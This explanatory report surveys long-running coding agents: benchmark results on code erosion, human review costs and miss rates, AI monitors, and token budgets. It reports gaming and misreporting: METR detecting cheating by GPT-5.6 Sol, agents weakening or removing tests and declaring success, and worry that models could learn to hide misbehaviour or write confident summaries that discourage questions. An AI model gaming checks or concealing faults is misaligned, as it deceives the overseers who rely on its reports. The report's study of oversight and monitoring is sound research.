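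The researchers tested 15 models, each in its developer's own harness where one existed, and told the agent just to solve the problem. A checkpoint counted as solved only if the program passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The best model, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of the checkpoints, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem.

| Tests the program has to pass | Checkpoints passed by GPT 5.5 |
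|---|---|
| Core features of the new specification | 66.8% |
| All tests of the new specification | 28.1% |
| All tests, including those from earlier checkpoints | 14.8% |

A principal who tested only the main features would have accepted two thirds of this work, but one checkpoint in seven passed the full test suite. At about half of the checkpoints where GPT 5.5 met all the new requirements, the program failed an older one.

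The benchmark also measures two kinds of untidiness. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or that match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated. It starts from the cyclomatic complexity of a function, CC, which counts the independent paths through it and rises with every branch. Each function gets a weight,

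mass = CC × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the fraction of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a function with a CC of 4 and 16 lines has a mass of 16, and one with a CC of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. A program with ten of the small functions and one of the large has an erosion of 200/360, or 56%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. From the start to the end of a problem, the average number of complicated functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the cost of each checkpoint more than doubled. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches instead of moving the shared logic into a helper.

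Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' code was about twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects (0.68 compared with 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose. Erosion also grew about five times faster per step in agents' code, but that comparison is weaker because a step was a whole new set of features for an agent and a change sampled from the project's history for people.

### Whether untidy code causes the failures

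An experiment with different instructions casts some doubt on the apparent finding that messy code makes agents fail. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for the human projects, but the share of checkpoints it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Tidier code didn't help the agent pass, at least over eight checkpoints or fewer. Agents may instead fail because later checkpoints are harder, or because one early mistake keeps failing the old tests. The harm from untidy code could also take longer to appear than these runs lasted.

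In Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, HumanLayer's founder, Dex Horthy, describes how his company let agents build a system with little supervision for three or four months. It deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. The system grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, and the company eventually abandoned all of it. Horthy blames "taste failures", poor design choices that the usual checks don't catch. Agents imitate the code they find in a project, so one bad choice makes the next more likely. Horthy has a commercial interest in this view, because HumanLayer sells tools that keep engineers involved in coding agents' work.

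Horthy also ran newer models on six of the SlopCodeBench problems. Fable and Sol each solved ten of the 30 checkpoints, over twice GPT 5.5's rate in the original study. With so few checkpoints, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%, and the six problems may have been easier than average. Every model still accumulated defects as the problems went on.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, is meant to measure the quality that ordinary tests miss. It grades a change by whether the project's maintainer, who decides which contributions to accept, would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A leading model therefore still falls short of a maintainer's standard on many tasks, although most of its changes might do what the instruction asked for. An agent working alone for a week would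 build later changes on top of the ones that fall short.

### Cheating on the check

A test suite works best when the agent is trying to do the task and not merely to pass. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it detected cheating.

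| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle figure has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The usual rule may also understate what the model can do, since an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

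METR's staff look for cheating, but a company that only checks whether the tests passed counts every cheat as a success, as in the last row of the table. It can reduce the risk by keeping the tests where the agent can't read or change them, as SlopCodeBench does, and by having the harness run them. The wording of the task may also help, since METR believes instructions and prompts affect how often models cheat.

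METR also found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggests the company would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer of these problems, because it might have learned to hide them.

### Cheap checks and silent failures

Agents can also reduce the work of checking. Osmani argues that tests, specifications and full trial runs used to be the laborious part of good software, and that a principal can now have an agent produce them. An agent with a good check can write a change, run the check, read the result and try again many times before a person sees anything. When the check misses a mistake, someone can turn that mistake into a new test so that it doesn't happen twice. Osmani would choose a much better feedback loop over a slightly better model, which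 implies that checking now limits agents more than model quality does. The argument rests on experience rather than measurements, but the currency example supports part of it, because better programming would not have corrected a date that the agent had misread and then tested against the same misreading.

*The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (Gorman, 2026), published four days after Osmani's essay, is much more pessimistic about agents checking their own work. Gorman, who trains software developers, suspects that many people who report successful runs of several hours or days haven't noticed that the work is broken. The agents weaken or remove tests, declare success and carry on, and later tasks build on the errors. Gorman cites a web browser and a C compiler from long experiments by people at Claude Code and Cursor, and says that neither worked. In Gorman's view, there is still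 no corroborated evidence of reliable long-running autonomy.

The mathematics results don't refute that, since an agent that fails on nine problems in ten isn't reliable. But they show that a long run can be worth trusting without being reliable, as long as a failure can't be mistaken for a success. When the agent must produce a formal proof, a failed attempt wastes only computation. Software rarely has a check that strong, so Gorman's worry applies most to jobs where an agent writes its own tests and nobody else tests the result.

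A principal can use mutation testing to find out how serious the problem is on a particular project. Gorman says this method usually exposes the problem. A tool makes many small changes to working code, such as turning a plus into a minus, and runs the test suite after each one. If the tests fail for 70 of 100 harmful changes, they miss about 30% of faults of that kind. The method needs no reviewer and can run overnight. It can't reveal whether the agent misread the instruction, because the program and the tests would share the same mistake.

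## Human oversight and the cost of review

A person who knows the purpose of an instruction can often notice that the agent misread it, even when the agent's tests contain the same misreading. But people's time is limited, and the amount a run needs depends on when they review the work and how much they have to read.

### When the person looks

Users of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that operates a web browser for them, can edit the agent's plan before it starts, must approve actions that can't be undone, and get a summary at the end (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). The table compares the main designs.

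| When the person looks | What they see | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | One proposed command or click | Constant interruptions, and the agent waits for each answer | The person approves by habit, or each step looks harmless alone |
| Before the run | The plan | One short reading | The agent carries out a good plan badly, or departs from it |
| At set points | The work since the last stop | A few longer interruptions | The damage happens between stops |
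| When a monitor raises a warning | Whatever the monitor flags | Little, unless there are many false alarms | The monitor misses the problem, or the person has lost track of the work |
| After the run | The result, and perhaps a record of the steps | One long review | Early mistakes have spread, and some actions are beyond recall |

Approving every action takes the most human time. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to fix the invoice program and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. The approvals would take 100 minutes, more than half the three hours in which a programmer could have done the job. They may also catch few mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even an attentive person reviewing one command at a time would struggle to notice that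 the agent had misread a currency policy.

Reading a plan takes a few minutes and can catch a wrong goal before the agent starts work. But the plan may leave out the detail that matters. "Convert each line at the correct rate" would satisfy an accountant who doesn't know which date's rate the agent will use. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

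Pausing the agent at set points suits long jobs, and the Salesforce principal who checked in once a day used a version of this. Warnings from a monitor take even less of the reviewer's time when nothing goes wrong, but the person who answers one has to work out what the agent has been doing. Review at the end lets the agent work alone the longest, so the value of the review depends almost entirely on how well people can judge a finished run.

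### How well people judge a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three jobs at once: adding a pizza to an online order, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could watch the agent, change its plan or take over the browser. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result, including ten of the 12 aquarium attempts. The most common problem in the aquarium job, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the children's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

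Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter formats: a flowchart of the steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart emphasises the process while hiding how well the agent carried out each step.

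In the third study, the researchers compared the checklist, now linked to the full record, with the ordinary Magentic-UI record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four in each format. Half of the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web. The counts in the second and third rows below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary record | Record with linked checklist |
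|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist made people somewhat faster and more confident, but they missed just as many errors. With 24 judgments per format, the true miss rate could be from about 28% to 65%. It may be lower in ordinary work, because the researchers favoured tasks that could not be checked from a single screenshot, and because participants were checking answers to somebody else's questions, whereas an accountant checking invoices would know what a plausible total looks like.

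### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task would take a person *H* hours, an agent succeeds at it with probability *p*, and instructing the agent and reviewing its work take *V* hours. If the person has to do the whole task after a failure, delegating it takes *V* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours of their time on average. That is less than *H* when

*pH* > *V*

Delegating a three-hour task saves time if instruction and review take less than about 1.4 hours, at the 46% success rate that EconoTimes reports for OpenAI's agents in October. For a six-hour task, at a 35% success rate, the limit is 2.1 hours. The longer task has the higher limit because each success saves more work, but it probably also takes longer to review. If instruction and review always took 40% as long as doing the task, delegating would save time on the three-hour task but not on the six-hour one.

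The condition assumes that the review catches every failure. If it misses a share *m* of failures, and each missed failure later costs *D* hours to find and put right, the condition becomes

*pH* > *V* + (1 − *p*)*m*(*D* − *H*)

The last term contains *D* − *H* rather than *D* because a person who misses a failure doesn't spend *H* hours redoing the task at the time. The table gives the maximum time that instruction and review can take before delegation stops saving time. It assumes that the loss from a missed failure is three times the hours needed to do the task by hand.

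| | Three-hour task | Six-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| March success rates, no failures missed | 41 minutes | 47 minutes |
| October success rates, no failures missed | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours |
| October success rates, 20% of failures missed | 44 minutes | 32 minutes |
| October success rates, 46% of failures missed | None | None |

A 20% miss rate cancels nearly all of the improvement since March for the three-hour task, and more than all of it for the six-hour one. The miss rate in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study was 46%. At that rate, delegating either task would lose time even if instruction and review took no time. Researchers checking their own experiments probably miss far fewer failures than that.

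The formula is too pessimistic when a failed attempt contains something useful, since the person doesn't have to start from nothing. It also needs adjusting for work that nobody would otherwise do. A researcher who has an agent try an extra experiment overnight loses only the time spent on instructions and review if the agent fails. *H* then stands for how many hours of the researcher's time the result is worth. This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers use agents so heavily for tasks the agents usually fail at.

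### Supervising several agents

A person can supervise other agents while one works alone. In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich studied the same problem with robots. They called the number of robots one person can manage the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, a person can attend to four others while it works, so the fan-out (the number of agents one person can manage) is five.

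Longer unattended runs should raise the fan-out, but only if interaction time doesn't grow with them. The table compares three assumptions about how long a person needs to spend on each run.

| Length of unattended run | Attention always takes 5 minutes | Attention takes 3 minutes plus a tenth of the run | Attention takes a quarter of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 agents | 5 agents | 5 agents |
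| 80 minutes | 17 agents | 8 agents | 5 agents |
| 8 hours | 97 agents | 10 agents | 5 agents |

If review time grows in proportion to the length of the run, longer runs don't raise the fan-out. In the middle column, the fan-out cannot exceed 11, however long the agents work alone. Halving the time it takes to check a result therefore helps a supervisor much more than doubling the time a model can run. At OpenAI in October, agents ran for about 46 hours per researcher per day, so even a researcher who spent eight hours only supervising could give each agent-hour only about ten minutes.

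The formula also assumes that agents never need attention at the same moment. In practice, finished work has to wait. If it arrives at random and review times vary widely, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With half-hour reviews, work waits two hours on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and nine and a half hours at 95%. If work arrives faster than the reviewer can read it, the queue keeps growing.

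### What happens to review when output grows

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Faros AI of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they are added to the main program. The average pull request was 154% larger and took 91% longer to review. Those figures imply about five times as much changed code, with roughly a quarter less review time per line. Bugs rose by 9%, and the organisations did not release software measurably more often or more quickly. Teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, and the data predate the agents of 2026.

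More recent evidence also suggests that reviewers are reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. The projects produced more code, but people made fewer review comments per line, and far fewer on code from accounts that run fleets of automated agents. The paper also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Comments are an imperfect measure, because good code needs fewer of them and a reviewer can read carefully without writing any. But if people respond to a growing workload by skimming, waiting times will understate the problem.

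### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that skipping review can be a rational choice. Their economic model gives every task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to discover a mistake. It can be milliseconds for code that won't compile, or years for a bad investment. More experienced experts can judge sooner, but they also earn more. Growth in computing power lowers the cost of automating a task but not the cost of verifying it.

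In Catalini and colleagues' model, a company automates a task when an agent costs less than a person, and can afford to verify the work when checking it costs less than a set budget. They call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They predict that companies will use agents for these tasks anyway, because much of the harm falls on others.

Suppose a company can pay a person $300 to do a job, or pay $200 for an agent to do it and $100 to check the result. Automating the job with a check saves nothing. If the agent's cost halves three times, to $25, the total falls to $125, and the check makes up 80% of it. Now suppose that one unchecked job in 20 goes wrong and causes $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is $500 per job, so a $100 check that catches the errors is worth paying for. But if customers or the public bear nine tenths of the damage,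 the company's expected loss is only $50 per job, and it saves money by skipping the check.

The assumption that verification stays expensive is partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues count automated checks, such as unit tests, as execution, so "verification" covers only the checks that people alone can do. The model therefore can't be used to predict how much of this work will remain, and it may shrink quickly in fields such as mathematics.

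Agents can also make human review cheaper, as the list of changed invoices does for the accountant. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in tools that help people verify work, but in their formula computing power has no effect on the cost of a check. They also count an expert's wage for the whole feedback time because, they argue, the expert is responsible for any mistake until it is discovered. This makes more sense for an investment fund than for an accountant who checks ten totals and then turns to other work.

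The model also assumes, questionably, that unverified work adds nothing to useful output. An agent that drafts internal notes correctly 95% of the time is valuable without any checks, because its mistakes do little harm. The model's main measure of risk, the "measurability gap", can also mislead. It is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If agents could cheaply do half of all tasks and people could afford to verify only the other half, the gap would be zero, even though people could afford to verify none of the agents' work.

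Despite these problems, the argument about incentives still holds, because it requires only that checks cost something and that the company doesn't pay for all the damage. Falling rates of review comments fit the prediction, though they would also fall if agents wrote better code.

### What supervision does to the supervisor

In Catalini and colleagues' model, people learn to check work by doing it themselves, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer experts to check agents later. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also erodes the skills of existing experts. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at doing it and know less about the current state of the job, so they are poorly prepared for the rare times when the agent needs help. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

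The loss of skill could also affect the agents. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, models may learn to write confident summaries that discourage questions. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk, not as an observed effect in deployed agents.

The evidence that AI use weakens skills is strongest for people who are still learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library impaired developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. It is less clear how much skill experienced reviewers lose over months of supervising agents, because much of that evidence is personal accounts. People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell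 and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to read, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work changes.

Proposed remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, do some of the work without AI, and take turns at supervision. An organisation can also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, much as mutation testing does for a test suite. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

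Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent expert chooses a piece of research or code and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI help. If they can't, the organisation must pause any release that depends on it. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The number of audits needed doesn't grow with the amount of code, so they are practical even when nobody can read everything. But 17 audits of a thousand contributions leave 983 unexamined, so audits can reveal a widespread lack of understanding while missing most of the faulty work.

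### Before the steps that can't be undone

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that where checkpoints are placed matters more than how many there are. A person should review a step beforehand if it is consequential and hard to reverse, such as a payment, a sent message or a change to a shared record. They should also review it if the agent is very uncertain or if the step affects someone other than the principal. If four of the invoice agent's 200 actions need review and each takes five minutes, the approvals take 20 minutes instead of 100, and the person has time to read what they approve.

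Public descriptions of agents seldom explain where such checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 documents: 46 research papers and 17 others, mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Forty documents clearly described how the agents use tools, and 37 clearly described what records the agents keep. Only six made clear where the checkpoints are, and two made clear how to recover from a wrong action. Some developers may have controls they don't describe, so the audit measures what outsiders can learn, not how safe the systems are.

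Checkpoints before irreversible steps don't catch every serious mistake. An agent that misreads the currency policy on the first day can write code all week without taking an irreversible step, and everything it builds may depend on the error. Someone needs to notice the misreading when it happens, and it may be a single line in a record of many thousands.

A monitor could look for such decisions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors. One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. Each model saw the session only up to the objection and had to identify the decision that most needed the user's confirmation. The models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when they read the original record. The range rose to 37% to 61% when they read a version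 organised by the researchers' program, which groups each request with the agent's actions and replies and links every item to its source.

Long records were harder for the monitors. For three of them, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of the original records to 42% on the longest third. Organising the evidence raised the average for the longest third by 11 points, but it was still well below the average for short records.

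The researchers then gave the same three monitors 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't. The first two columns of figures below show the monitors' results with organised evidence. The last two apply those results to 100 runs, ten of which contain such a decision.

| Monitor | Decisions caught | False alarms | Warnings in 100 runs | Share of warnings that are justified |
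|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 85 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 33 | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 20 | 27% |

GPT-5.6 Luna would interrupt the person in most runs, which is hardly better than having them look at every run. GLM-5.3 would save far more of their attention but miss nearly half of the important decisions. The sessions contain only decisions that users noticed and objected to, so the results may not apply to decisions that people overlook.

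Sun and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings improved people's judgment. But when they added the monitor to OpenAI's Codex for five research tasks, Codex raised a problem in each that it had not mentioned without the monitor. In one case, an apparent improvement came from training on data derived from the validation set, which researchers keep separate to test a model. Codex kept the original version and reported the leak, which a person reading only the final score would have missed.

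## Budgets for tokens and compute

The budget for an agent's work has to cover the run itself, every failed attempt before it, and the monitors and reviewers that read the work. These costs are hard to predict and can grow faster than the size of the job.

### What a run consumes

Tokens are usually the main expense. Suppliers charge several times more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Some tools, such as paid search engines, also charge for each call. Research agents need hardware for their experiments, so the Salesforce agent had a limit on GPU-hours. Elapsed time also matters if someone is waiting for the result.

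An agent can also spend money on the principal's behalf. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the external budget, as opposed to the internal budget for the agent's own computation. An agent that manages a warehouse might use $5 of tokens to order $100,000 of stock, so a token limit would not control its largest expense.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with tests to check the fixes. An average run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation about code, mostly because the agents read so much.

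### Why cost can rise faster than length

The harness sends the model the whole history again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the total the model reads is

*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) ≈ *kn*²/2

If the model rereads the full history at every step, a run of 1,000 steps that each add 2,000 tokens produces 2 million new tokens, but the model reads about a billion. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the number of tokens it reads.

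A limit on the context stops this growth. Once the context reaches the limit, the total number of tokens read grows only in proportion to the number of steps. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, an agent can read at most 200 million tokens in 1,000 steps. With compaction, the total is nearer 100 million, because the context shrinks to a short summary each time it fills up.

With caching, the supplier stores the results of processing text and charges much less when the same text comes back at the start of the next call. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists prices per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5: $4.40 for new input, $5.50 to store input in the cache, $0.22 to reread it and $22 for output. The table applies these prices to the 1,000-step run.

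| What the harness does with the history | Tokens read | Reading cost without caching | Reading cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 1 billion | $4,400 | $231 |
| Compacts at 1 million tokens | 500 million | $2,200 | $121 |
| Compacts at 200,000 tokens | 100 million | $450 | $34 |

The first row is hypothetical, because the largest context windows hold about a million tokens. If the model writes a quarter of the new tokens, output adds $11, bringing the cost of the run in the last row to about $45.

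The cost of real runs grows more slowly than the square of their length. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) analysed 600 published runs by two open models and found that doubling the number of steps multiplied the cost by about 2.3. Growth was slower partly because some of the bill was for new input and output rather than for rereading earlier text, and the longest runs also had smaller tool results. With nearly perfect caching, 98.6% of the input came from the cache, so an estimate that ignored caching would be about seven times too high. If caching worked only 75% as well, it would be 2.4 times too high.

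### Savings in the harness

Even at the cached price, rereading made up 53% and 73% of the cost of the longest sessions in the two groups of runs that Park and colleagues studied. Rereading 100,000 tokens of history costs 2.2 cents per Opus 5.5 call, as much as writing 1,000 tokens. An agent that needs ten files should therefore request them in one step. It should also avoid reading whole files to find a few lines, since agents later used only 27% of the text their tools returned.

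Park and colleagues built software that makes changes like these to existing harnesses, and cut costs by up to 35% with little loss of accuracy. They also found that on 100 coding tasks, Claude Code and Codex often cost twice as much as a harness with only a command line, but succeeded about as often. The tasks were much shorter than most real sessions, so the comparison may not hold for a week-long job.

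Compacting earlier also saves money. Lowering the limit from 380,000 tokens to 160,000 would cut the average context by more than half. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that the lower limit made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from about 60% to 38% on a test of reproducing research papers.

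On one benchmark, the first summary also left out about a third of the rules against cheating, a loss that the scores don't show. Agents could recover their progress from files, but the rules existed only in the deleted history. Having a cheaper model write the summaries lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points. A principal who wants the savings should keep the rules in the context when the history is summarised, and test a cheap summariser with the model that will use its summaries.

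### The price of trying again

If every attempt costs *c* and has an independent chance *p* of success, the average cost of a success is

*c*/*p*

A $45 run that succeeds half the time costs $90 per success. The cost *c* should include whatever check identifies the successful attempt.

The formula fails when an agent can't do some of the tasks at all, as with GPT-5 on the METR tasks near its time horizon. The table assumes that GPT-5 always solves a third of these tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance of solving each remaining task on each attempt. The principal retries only the unsolved tasks.

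| Attempt | Share of tasks still unsolved beforehand | Share of all tasks newly solved | Cost per new success at $45 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 50% | $90 |
| Second | 50% | 8.3% | $270 |
| Third | 42% | 4.2% | $450 |
| Fourth | 38% | 2.1% | $810 |

If attempts were independent, every row would cost $90. After three failures, there is an 89% chance that the agent will never solve the task.

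Agents also tend to use more tokens per attempt on tasks they can't solve. In Bai and colleagues' study, all eight models solved 230 of the tasks, and none solved another 100. The models generally used more tokens on those 100. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2.

### Caps and visible budgets

The simplest control is a hard cap. When a run reaches the cap, the harness ends it, whatever its state. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested caps on agents that answered difficult questions by searching the web. In some runs, the harness also showed the model how much of its budget remained. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the cost per correct answer calculated from the other figures.

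| Limit on searches and on page visits | Budget shown to the model | Correct answers | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| 30 of each | No | 10.5% | 8.0 cents | 76 cents |
| 10 of each | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| 10 of each | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

The tightest cap cut cost by 47% and accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Showing agents their budget brought accuracy back to the level of the loosest cap at 31% lower cost. It also helped when plenty of budget remained, because agents that couldn't see their budget often settled for an answer or gave up early.

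Telling small models their budget may not be enough to keep them within it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told two small Qwen models their total and remaining budgets at every step. Without further training, the larger one stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training that rewarded only successes within the budget made both models better at finishing tasks within it. When they had few steps, the trained agents made more tool calls in each one. Another method, which penalised every overspend, generally kept the models within budget most often but produced fewer successes within the budget, possibly because the models became too cautious near the limit.

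Subagents' caps have to fit within the budget for the whole job. If a lead agent with a $50 cap can start ten subagents with their own $50 caps, the job can cost $550. The harness can prevent this by taking each subagent's allowance out of the lead agent's budget.

Subagents can also reduce costs, because none of them has to reread the others' histories. In the earlier example, ten subagents that take 100 steps each would together read 100 million tokens, compared with a billion for one agent that kept everything. Park and colleagues estimated the savings by recalculating the cost of recorded runs as if each subtask had carried only the history it needed. The saving rose from 2% in the shortest runs to 30% in the longest. They did not rerun the agents for this estimate, so it doesn't show whether the work would have been as good.

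### Stopping a run that is going to fail

A harness can also prompt the model after each step to predict whether it can still finish the task within its budget, and end the run if the model predicts that it can't. Lin and colleagues applied this rule to recorded runs by five models. It would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

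The value of the work determines whether that is a good trade. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed and each run costs $45. A rule that saves half the tokens in the failed runs saves $900. If the rule also ends three runs that would have succeeded, it is worth using only if each success is worth less than $300. For a job that would take a person a full day, the principal would probably do better to let the agent continue.

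The savings would be larger if models detected failure sooner. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. All the models also underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. Lin and colleagues found that performance on a task was only weakly related to accuracy in predicting its budget needs, so choosing a stronger model doesn't solve the problem.

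### Starting with a cheaper model

Many harnesses save money by using more than one model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found ten that do this, mainly to reduce costs. In a cascade, a cheap model tries the task first and an expensive one starts again if it fails. This saves money if

*p* > cost of the cheap attempt / cost of the expensive attempt

where *p* is the cheap model's chance of success.

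Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, used recorded runs of two open models on SWE-bench Verified to simulate a cascade. The cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than the large model alone, and 33.5% fewer on easy tasks. The small model solved roughly 43% of all tasks and 62% of the easy ones. Both savings are consistent with the small model using a little over a quarter as many GPU-hours per attempt as the large one.

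The cascade solved 73.4% of the tasks, compared with 71.2% for the large model alone, but took an average of 84.5 minutes per task, up from 41.6. The delay matters a great deal when someone is waiting for an answer, though little when the tasks run overnight.

The simulation also used the benchmark's own tests to decide when the small model had failed. A principal rarely has tests that good. If the verifier missed a fifth of the small model's failures, the cascade would accept wrong answers on about 11% of all tasks, saving the money it would have spent running the large model on them. The large model would have solved about half of those tasks, so the success rate would fall by about six percentage points.

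### Switching models partway through

Continuing a cheap model's work can cost more than discarding it and starting again. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), agents switched models partway through SWE-bench Verified tasks, either between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 or between GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The table covers only tasks in which the agent switched models.

| Approach | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
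|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model only | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Cheap, then strong with the full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Cheap, then strong with only the edited files | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Cheap, then strong from the beginning | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

With the full history, the strong model recovered less than half of the difference in quality. It did better with only the edited files, which suggests the cheap model's reasoning had misled it. For Claude, restarting was cheaper and more successful than continuing with the full history. The last row assumes that a restarted strong model does as well as one that worked alone from the start.

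Switching from the stronger model, Opus, to the weaker one, Haiku, worked better than the reverse. When Opus began the work and Haiku finished it with the full history, the pair solved 65.6% of the tasks at $0.51 per task. On the same tasks, Haiku alone solved 54.6% at $0.41 and Opus alone solved 75.8% at $0.85. Removing Opus's history lowered the success rate, so Haiku benefited from Opus's reasoning.

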